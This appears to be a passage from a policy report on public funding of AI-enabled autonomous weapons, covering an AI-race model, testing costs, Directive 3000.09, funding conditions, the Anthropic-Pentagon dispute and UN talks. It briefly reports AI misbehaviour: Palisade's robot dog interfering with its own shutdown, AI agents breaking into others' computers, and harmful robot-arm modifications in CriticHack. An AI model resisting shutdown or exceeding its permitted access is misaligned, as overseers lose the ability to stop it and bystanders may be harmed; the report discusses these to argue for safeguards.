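Hegseth justified the June reorganisation by writing that adversaries "collectively produce millions of unmanned systems each year". Officials in Beijing or Moscow could cite the American budget request to justify their own spending. If each government then tests less to avoid falling behind, they all end up with riskier weapons and none gains an advantage.

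Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this kind of contest in *Racing to the precipice*, first published in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

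A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, so a team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth es to it, so it gains esd/μ. But lower safety hurts it in the cases where it wins anyway, which happens one time in n, so it loses d/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

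s = μ/(ne)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Safety falls as enmity grows because each team has more to lose if a rival wins, so it accepts a greater chance of disaster to keep the rival from winning. Safety rises with μ because cutting corners is less likely to change who wins when differences in skill are large.

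More information can make things worse. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford

s = Δ/e

before it tempts the runner-up to gamble. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when nobody knew anything.

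Money doesn't appear in the model, but we can treat it as raising a team's capability. The leader then chooses more safety if funding widens its lead, and less if funding helps the runner-up catch up. If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the rival spends enough to halve the lead, safety falls to 0.25. Michael told senators that the United States had a lead of six to 12 months over China in AI and might extend it. In the model, extending the lead would lower the risk, provided that China didn't respond by closing the gap.

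Several of the model's assumptions fit weapons poorly. Neither side wins the race for good, because armies keep replacing their drones and both sides can have them at once. The harm from a bad drone is also shared unequally. It falls mostly on the soldiers who use it and on people near the target, so commanders have a selfish reason to test their drones, which the model leaves out. Reliability is also part of a weapon's capability, so an army gains no advantage over its enemy by skipping tests if its drones then attack its own trucks.

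The model's assumptions fit better when faults are rare and mostly harm the other side or civilians. They fit best for something like a self-copying cyber agent, whose failure could harm everyone. For ordinary drones, the model shows how rivalry could reduce safety but gives no usable estimate of how much. Its percentages follow from invented values for μ and e.

### What money can buy for safety

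A drone from the Drone Dominance programme costs about $2,900, going by the planned total. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If every trial destroyed a drone, the drones alone would cost about $88 million, or 9% of the programme's budget. To keep unintended engagements constant as the fleet grew, the failure rate would have to be below 1 in 680,000. Showing that would take about two million trials and, on the same assumption, cost about $6 billion.

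The programme's $1 billion couldn't pay for that, but 11% of the $53.6 billion request could. Real tests also need ranges, instruments and staff, and each update to the drone adds to the cost. A poorly funded programme may be more dangerous than a well-funded one that buys the same drones, because it can afford less testing.

Governments already pay for some of this work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Assured Autonomy programme to develop ways of checking systems that learn, before and during use. Private companies have less reason to fund methods that their competitors could use for free. The Army is also giving developers more access to its test ranges, where they can hear directly from the soldiers who will use their products. That should reveal practical faults earlier, though developers testing their own drones have no particular incentive to look for the worst ones.

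Giving a weapon's safety monitor its own radar or heat sensor makes the monitor less likely to share the learned policy's blind spots, which extra trials can't do. The sensor adds cost and weight, however, and on a $2,900 drone it might be the first thing a designer removes to save money.

### The case for paying

A strong argument for funding is that it could keep soldiers out of danger. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Warfare* describes its aim as substituting machines "for our troops in harm's way". Mine clearing is a good example because it endangers people, and a machine can do it without attacking anyone. Michael told senators that the United States wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The benefit is less certain for attack drones, since a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be more willing to start a fight. In RAND's wargame, players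 treated attacks on uncrewed vehicles as less serious, and the conflict then escalated.

Deterrence is harder to assess because nobody can observe the wars it prevents. Hegseth argues that the military needs large numbers of cheap autonomous systems alongside its expensive weapons, so that an attacker would face constant pressure and lose more money than the defender. An enemy who expected to lose a costly ship to cheap drones might decide not to attack, which would avoid the unintended engagements that a war could bring. But the same drones could frighten a rival into striking first if it thought an attack was coming.

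Supporters add that rivals will build these weapons anyway. This is probably true of the simpler ones. Russia and Ukraine are already producing them during a war, and American restraint would not stop either country. That is a good reason to have drone defences, which account for over a quarter of the $53.6 billion. It doesn't justify skipping tests, because an unreliable drone is no more useful when the enemy has a large fleet.

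Governments also pay to have a say. Slotkin pointed out that the American government funded the atomic bomb project, whereas private companies now lead in AI. She said a company should not "get to decide what the rules are". A government that buys nothing has less influence over how AI companies build their systems.

Influence doesn't always make weapons safer, however. In the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its position as a customer to push for fewer limits. It wanted "all lawful use" of the models, and Michael complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and developing weapons. Within a few months, another part of the government used the same kind of leverage to opposite effect. The revised contract with the National Security Agency dropped that demand and added a limit on processing data about American citizens.

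### Cause or coincidence

To show that funding causes accidents, researchers would need to compare failure rates across similar programmes with different budgets, or within one programme as its budget changed. Armies rarely publish how often these weapons fail or how much they are used. The known accidents don't show whether funding was a cause. The Patriot shootdowns and the Lohatla gun accident happened long before the present rise in spending. The American drone boats failed during a well-funded push for autonomy in 2025, but the reported causes were software faults and human error, which could also have occurred in a cheaper programme.

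Private companies built the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and no weapons budget caused those break-ins. But public money could spread the problem by bringing the same technology into weapons sooner.

There is better evidence about hurried spending. In 2017 the economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney published a study of purchases by US government agencies, which often lose money they don't commit by the end of the year. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the average for other weeks, and information technology projects begun that week had substantially lower quality ratings. This is fairly good evidence that pressure to spend quickly can produce worse software. But the projects weren't weapons, and a low rating for a late or over-budget computer system doesn't show that a hurriedly bought weapon would be more likely to attack a target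 its operators didn't intend.

The evidence that large budgets reduce testing is weaker than it first appears. Hegseth cut the testing office in May 2025 to speed up weapons delivery, nearly a year before the $54.6 billion request. A belief that rivals are getting ahead could explain both decisions. If so, refusing the money would not by itself restore the testing. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* reports Michael's view that, without the extra money, the department might prioritise cheap autonomous weapons over more expensive ones. Congress could then approve a smaller defence budget and still fund almost as many drones, with no more people to check them.

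## Conditions a state can attach to its funding

Conditions on how a government spends its money can make weapons safer in a way that a smaller budget alone wouldn't, because the government could buy fewer drones and still skip the tests. The most dependable conditions are limits that engineers can build into a weapon and testers can check, such as a boundary it can't cross or a shut-off its software can't disable. Approval procedures and legal reviews also matter, but they depend on the officials who run them, and the United States is revising its main procedure largely out of public view.

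### Limits built into the weapon

| Condition | What it guards against | Who can check it | Main military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning after activation | Drift away from the policy that testers examined | Testers, by comparing the weights before and after a mission | The weapon can't learn from the enemy during a mission |
| Limits on area, time and type of target | Harm beyond the planned attack | Testers on a range, and the commander who sets the limits | Targets that leave the area escape |
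| Safe behaviour when the radio link fails | Attacks that nobody can supervise | Testers, by jamming the weapon | An enemy can prevent attacks by jamming |
| A tested means of deactivation | A weapon that ignores or resists an order to stop | Testers who had no part in building it | Extra parts, and another way in for a hijacker |

A ban on learning after activation responds to the worries that training produces unintended behaviour and that tests will miss it. The weapon's control policy can't change during a mission, so the test record still describes the weapon that flies. Testers can verify that the policy's weights haven't changed with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any of them does. A drone that destroys itself can't be checked afterwards, so its maker would have to store the weights in memory that the drone can read but not alter.

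A ban on learning during missions would give up little military capability today, because there is no good evidence that any fielded weapon learns this way. The ban could become a greater disadvantage later if enemies learn to exploit machines that never change, though retraining between missions would partly offset this. If a language model controls the robot, instructions and memories that build up during use change its behavior even when its weights are fixed, so the condition should also require operators to clear them between missions.

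Limits on area and time reduce the number of wrong targets a weapon can reach, so they mainly address the scale of the harm. They don't make the weapon better at recognising targets. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for half an hour can reach any point within 50 km, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. A boundary 5 km from the launch point cuts that to about 79 square kilometres, so if buses are spread evenly across the region, the drone can reach only 1% as many.

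The boundary works only if the drone measures its position correctly. An enemy who sends false satellite-navigation signals could make it fly out of its area while its software still shows it inside, so it needs a second source of position data, such as sensors that track its own motion. Limits on target type are weaker because they usually depend on the same recognition software that might be wrong. They are more reliable when they depend on a simple physical signal, such as a radar emission.

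A weapon that loses its link can hold fire, fly home, land or destroy itself, and the right choice depends on the weapon. A drone that flies home with a live warhead may endanger its own side, and in the US Navy's California test, another boat hit the one that had stalled. Holding fire is the safest rule for attacks, but it gives the enemy a reason to jam. Suppose an enemy jams six flights in ten. If every jammed drone holds fire, the army loses six attacks. If an operator had already approved a target on three of those flights, the army could let those drones finish and lose only three attacks. That approval should expire after a minute or two, because the target may have moved or civilians may have arrived.

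The shut-off should be a separate circuit that disarms the warhead or cuts the power. Palisade's robot dog could interfere with its own shutdown because its software had access to the code that controlled it. Testers should try the shut-off many times, including when the control policy would earn a higher score by continuing. No operator could use it in time against a weapon that turns and fires within seconds, and jamming may block the command. A timer that disarms the warhead automatically is therefore a useful addition.

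The evidence for all four conditions is indirect, because nobody has published a comparison of similar weapons with and without them. The case for them rests on how the failures arise and on engineers being able to write most of these limits as short rules that don't depend on the learned policy.

### Approval under Directive 3000.09

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The 2023 version from the U.S. Department of Defense is the most detailed public procedure for approving autonomous weapons. It also contains a rule about money, since the armed services may consider supporting only weapons that are lawful, technically feasible and consistent with the Directive. The procedure runs as follows:

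1. Officials decide whether the weapon needs senior review, and document the reason if they decide that an exemption applies.
2. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, check the design.
3. The service that wants the weapon tests it under realistic conditions, including countermeasures an enemy might take.
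4. Before fielding, the policy chief and the vice chairman check the finished weapon, this time with the head of acquisition.
5. After fielding, the service watches for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

In the design review, the three officials must confirm that commanders can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. They must also confirm that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intends or, if it cannot, will stop or request operator input. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets and include protection against tampering. The officials also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

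The review before fielding requires demonstrations instead of plans. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and follow clear steps to deactivate the weapon's functions. Tests must have shown that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and lawyers must have completed their own review.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
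- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

A Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship against missiles would normally fall under the second exemption, while a drone sent to hunt for radars would need the full review. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests and allow appropriate human judgment. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon for a different kind of mission.

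Any of the senior reviewing officials can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The Directive doesn't define urgent need or say when a waiver expires. An urgent weapon should still be tested, because the waiver covers only the senior review and testing is a separate duty. In practice, the amount of testing would depend on the people trying to field the weapon quickly.

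Learning makes the fifth step much more important. After the first operational tests, any change to a system requires new checks to ensure that its critical safety features still work. The system needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. An army that retrains a drone every week would therefore have to test each version but often wouldn't need another senior review. The Directive does not expressly forbid learning after activation, but a weapon that changes its weights in flight is hard to reconcile with the retesting rule, because it would acquire a new policy before anyone could test it.

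These steps respond mainly to the worry that testing and supervision will miss a fault. Their drawback for the military is delay, but enforcement is the larger weakness, because every official who approves a weapon works for the department that wants it. The Directive also sets no numerical limit on failures. It defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so two officials could reach different decisions from the same test results. The Pentagon hasn't published a list of weapons it has refused, so outsiders can't tell how often the review stops one.

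The Directive also omits some of the most important systems. It doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, although a self-copying cyber agent could spread harm further than any drone, and it may not cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security also calls for the definitions to be updated, but not replaced.

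At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Another witness, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested asking what happens when a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Those questions apply equally to targeting programs and drones.

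### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives officials reasons both to loosen the rules and to tighten them. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Trump also asked officials to produce standard test methods within 120 days and to plan a test range for national-security AI, if Congress provides the money.

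Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that after an accident on an ally's territory, the United States might lose its bases or its right to fly there. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such accidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. His six questions included how the Pentagon would prevent such manipulation, whether it had briefed allies, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm.

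His strongest point is about enemies, because an enemy who finds a rare fault can trigger it repeatedly. The letter is less convincing as an argument against any revision of the Directive. Gallego asked about a revision that nobody had written yet, and it could close the gap for cyber agents or add a numerical limit on failures.

The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive has become public. On 16 September Military Times was still describing the 2023 version as the policy. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The new doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, and it raises the possibility that the speed of war will require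 "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that humans remain in the loop for critical decisions.

A separate memo on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, may indicate where policy is heading. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main instructions. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials should issue interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon.

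These are reasonable rules for a net or a jammer aimed at small drones, and accepting another service's test results saves money. They would be riskier for a learned policy that attacks vehicles, because someone has to decide whether a retrained network counts as a material change, and *CriticHack* showed with robot arms that a harmful change can come with a higher success rate. The memo's final wording is also uncertain, since Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

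### Rules that lawmakers attach to the money

The European Union has the clearest funding ban. Regulation 2021/697, which set up the European Defence Fund, makes projects ineligible if they develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. The Fund can still pay for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. A 2024 amendment changed the Fund's finances but not the ban, so the ban is probably still in force. The current rules expire at the end of 2027, and lawmakers will have to decide whether their successor keeps the ban.

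The European Commission enforces the ban by screening proposals before it awards money. This is more effective than asking for the money back later, but the test is easy to pass on paper because the regulation requires only that meaningful human control be possible and doesn't define "meaningful". It is also unclear whether attacking a crewed tank counts as a strike against humans. The ban restricts European armies only slightly, because the Fund pays for research and development, and governments can still buy such weapons from their national budgets.

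The United States has no equivalent ban, but Congress has required the Pentagon to report to it. The defence act for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it. If the Pentagon had finished its revision on time without announcing it publicly, the committees should have heard by early October. The act for fiscal 2025 added an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Reporting takes the military little effort and can expose a weak procedure, but it doesn't stop a payment unless lawmakers act on it.

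The Senate's draft defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 would go much further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished work on it in June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main provisions. The bill would write the Directive's review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop or interrupt them, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The bill would also prohibit using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

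The language mostly follows a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. The committee largely endorsed these weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

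A requirement that weapons keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets would be hard to meet in battle, because a drone that explodes on impact destroys its own records, and jamming may prevent it from sending them first. Engineers could have it transmit a short summary whenever it has a link, but that would cover only part of the flight. Another provision would give more weapons to check to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the independent testing office that Hegseth has already shrunk. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

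None of this is law yet, and in mid-November the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated. Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the committee, expects Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January, the bill dies and the new Congress must start again. The provisions on autonomous weapons might still survive, because Reed is in line to chair the committee, as Greenberg Traurig reported.

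The Pentagon can also act without Congress in some areas. Project Agincourt's leaders plan to discuss buying powers for the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command with lawmakers by 31 December. But if no legislation follows, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the leaders' memo, which Vincent obtained. The Directive's testing rules would still apply to the new command, because they cover weapons however the Pentagon buys them. But the command could affect how carefully people follow those rules, since the Pentagon has asked the project's office to design a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

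### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews, and the Directive extends them to modified weapons.

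A legal review is meant to catch unlawful weapons rather than machines that go rogue, but it also helps with unintended engagements. A lawyer can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them, so the reviewer can insist on tests that a programme might otherwise skip. This works only if the reviewer has the time and technical help to understand the results. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a gun with a new sight but too few for a learned policy with thousands of pages of test data.

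States enforce Article 36 on themselves. No international body checks the reviews, and the Protocol doesn't require anyone to publish them. Only a minority of states are known to have a standing procedure for conducting them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could learn from a full review what causes the weapon to make errors. A government could still publish who conducted the review, which uses it covered and what limits the lawyers imposed.

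Retraining a weapon weakens its legal review, just as it weakens its test record. If lawyers approve a drone for use against warships at sea and the army then retrains it to find trucks in towns, their approval is very weak evidence that the new version is lawful. A funding condition can address this by limiting each approval to one version of the weights and a stated set of uses. Small updates could then get a shorter review, as long as someone other than the developer decides which updates are small.

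### Incident reports

Incident reports help reveal faults that tests missed and that many weapons share. Suppose 20 army units each fly 50 sorties with drones whose software misidentifies a target once every 500 sorties on average. The army should expect two mistakes, most likely in different units. Each unit might dismiss its own as bad luck, but someone who sees both reports can compare the recordings and suspect a common fault.

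The Senate bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Pilots in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a NASA system since 1976, and investigators have used the reports to warn airlines about hazards. Aviation suits this kind of reporting, though, because airlines want every flight to land safely. A commander may count a mission as a success even if the drone nearly hit a bus, and would then have little reason to report the near miss.

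Suppliers should also have to report failures. The manufacturer of the Lohatla gun hadn't told South Africa about a similar failure abroad, and a duty to warn every customer might have led someone to inspect the army's guns earlier. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a separate Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon.

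A repository also needs people to read it. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding the platform that managed their data, according to Military Times. A senior committee meant to oversee the work had also stopped meeting. The main military drawback of reporting is that a list of weaknesses would be very valuable to an enemy, which justifies keeping the details secret but doesn't justify failing to collect them.

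### When the supplier sets the terms

A company can also attach conditions by prohibiting certain uses of its product, as the AI company Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 and in September insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court filing as reported by The Vanguard USA.

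The talks failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Claude in military work. Because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. It also worried that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled for the department by two to one, and the majority found that it had "reasonably feared" such a change, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not question the company's good intentions, but in their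 view the law depended on its actions rather than its motives.

Anthropic argues that the designation punished it for its views on AI safety, and that the court has turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any contractor. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation under the other law "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

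The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws, so for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public by then.

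How much the limit on autonomous weapons would have restricted the military is debatable. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. If that is true, the limit would have changed little in current operations. But the new targeting doctrine describes a future in which the military may want AI to do so, and planners would understandably worry that a supplier could veto that use in the middle of a war.

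A supplier's terms are useful as a precaution because the company may know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable to control a weapon. But the terms cover only that company's product, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with fewer scruples. A legal rule would apply to every supplier and wouldn't depend on the judgement of one company's managers.

The presidential memorandum would also limit what suppliers can do after delivery. It tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies should generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Temporary exceptions can last no more than a year, and agency heads must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

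This rule improves safety because a hijacker could use a supplier's remote switch. But it also creates a risk if the supplier discovers a dangerous fault and has to wait for permission to fix it. A contract could require the supplier to warn the army within a day and let a named officer ground the weapons immediately.

### An invented programme, paid for in stages

A government can put many of these conditions into one contract by releasing the money in stages. This most directly addresses the worry that public funding itself raises the risk, because each further payment depends on safety evidence as well as delivery. Suppose a government has $400 million to spend on a reusable drone that searches a set area for missile launchers.

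| Payment | What the programme must show first | Result that stops payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, $20 million | Written limits on area, time and targets, a separate shut-off circuit, a preliminary legal review | The maker refuses to give independent testers access |
| Trials with dummy warheads, $60 million | 3,000 simulated missions inside the limits, and 300 successful uses of the shut-off | One failed shut-off, or weights that change in flight |
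| First 200 drones, $70 million | No more than one wrong target in 473 independent range trials | A second wrong target, or an attack outside the area |
| Remaining drones, $250 million | Six months of complete records from the first 200, and a final legal review | Missing records, or an unexplained fault that every drone may share |

If the range trials go badly, the government will have spent $80 million, a fifth of the budget, and won't yet have bought a fleet it would be reluctant to scrap.

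The test uses 473 trials and allows one wrong target mainly because this is fairer to manufacturers than 300 trials with none allowed. Both tests give the same assurance that the error rate is probably below 1%, since a drone that errs once in 100 flights has only about a 5% chance of passing either. But a good drone that errs once in 1,000 flights would fail the 300-trial test 26% of the time through bad luck, compared with about 8% for the 473-trial test. This lower risk of failing a good drone makes the rule easier to enforce when a drone does fail.

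The contract also has to limit retries. A drone with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test. If the manufacturer could run the test five times without changing the drone, the chance of passing at least once would be 22%. Every failed attempt should stay on the record, and the manufacturer should have to explain and fix the failure before trying again. The government should pay for test time whatever the result, so that reporting a fault doesn't immediately cost the manufacturer money.

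An error rate just below 1% would still be far too high for a large fleet. If each of the first 200 drones flew 20 missions, they could choose as many as 40 wrong targets. A person should therefore approve every engagement during those six months, and the drone should record which target it would have attacked. Independent reviewers could later check the recordings, including the targets that operators approved, because operators may accept the drone's mistakes. If the missions were independent and the reviewers found no errors in 4,000 of them, the army could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.075%. The army would have good reason to consider letting the drone attack without approval only after such a result, and only in conditions like those the drone had already met.

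There is some evidence that stages like these help control costs and schedules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has long found that weapons programmes tend to have smaller cost overruns and delays if they prove their technology before committing to production. Nobody has shown that the same practice reduces unintended engagements.

This arrangement would be hardest to keep during a war. A government under attack might reasonably decide that waiting six months would lead to more deaths than the drone's mistakes would. The contract could allow a waiver for 50 drones that lapses after 90 days, but still require human approval and a record of every flight. Soldiers would get some drones quickly, and the government would have to review the records before paying for more.

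## What states have agreed and failed to agree

A government that attaches conditions to its own spending doesn't bind anyone else. States have agreed on a non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons and on two more years of work, but not on binding rules. In the last days of drafting, they cut much of the language that mattered for self-learning weapons.

### Why one country's restraint may not be enough

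Some precautions are worth taking whatever a rival does, such as testing drones properly so that they destroy fewer of the army's own trucks. Other precautions give up a military advantage. If two armies both make their drones hold fire when jammed, neither gains an advantage over the other, but an army that secretly drops the rule can finish attacks that its enemy can't. As in the model of an AI race, each side may then drop the rule for fear that the other will, even if both would prefer that everyone kept it.

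The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined, has come under this kind of pressure. In 2025 five members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave, citing the Russian threat. They had kept to the ban for years without Russia, so their restraint wasn't futile, but they abandoned it once they felt endangered.

An agreement on autonomous weapons would therefore need to include the states that build them. It would also have to define the forbidden weapons clearly enough that everyone can recognise a breach, and give each state a way to check whether the others comply.

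### The text of September 2026

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts finished its report in the early hours of 5 September, after three years of talks. All 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons accepted the report, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, but it is not binding. It defines autonomous weapons, affirms that control and human judgment are necessary for using them lawfully in war, and lists measures for exercising both.

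Italy's delegate said at a preparatory meeting the following week that people can exercise that control "directly or indirectly". Panama complained at the same meeting that the report lacks some practical guidance on how to do so. Both remarks appear in the meeting's machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye had already said that it did not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript of the Group's last afternoon. The wording therefore seems to leave room for the American approach, in which a commander can exercise judgment before launch.

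According to Human Rights Watch, the final version omits earlier references to design and development and to ethical considerations, along with the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to the law of armed conflict instead of international law in general, which leaves out the human rights rules that would govern police use.

Earlier drafts and delegates' statements support most of this list. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS said that states must take its rules into account in the "design, development, and use" of these weapons, and must not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. On 3 September the Chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked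 weakening states' existing duties.

The December draft does not contain the words predictability, reliability or traceability, although Brazil said they had appeared in every earlier version. The four technical terms were in the draft of July 2026, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some delegations objected that the disputed terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war, so the Chair tried to save them on 3 September by adding explanations. They disappeared within the next two days. A definition would have answered the objection, which has some merit because "explainable" could mean anything from a plain account of why a drone attacked a truck to a full analysis of its neural network.

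France's list of missing elements also included two that bear directly on learning: limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and legal reviews of modified systems. The American delegate confirmed that the Group had run out of time to agree on reviews of modifications. It is less clear what happened to the limits on changing mission parameters. Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph about mission parameters on the last afternoon, so negotiators either cut the limits that night or left a version that France considered too weak to count.

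| Reported missing from the final text | What it could have required for a weapon that learns |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Attention to the rules during training, when the weapon acquires its behaviour |
| Predictability | Commanders who can foresee what it will do where they plan to use it |
| Reliability | Evidence that it seldom fails in those conditions |
| Explainability | An account of why it selected a target, which is hard to get from a neural network |
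| Traceability | Records of which version of the policy flew and what it did |
| Limits on changing its own mission parameters | No widening of its own area or targets through learning after activation |
| Reviews of modified systems | A new legal check when retraining changes how it selects targets |

The last two matter most for systems that learn, because they would have covered a policy that changes after testers or lawyers have approved it. Losing "design and development" also matters more for a learned policy than for written rules, because a commander who chooses where to use a drone still can't correct a misleading pattern in its training images.

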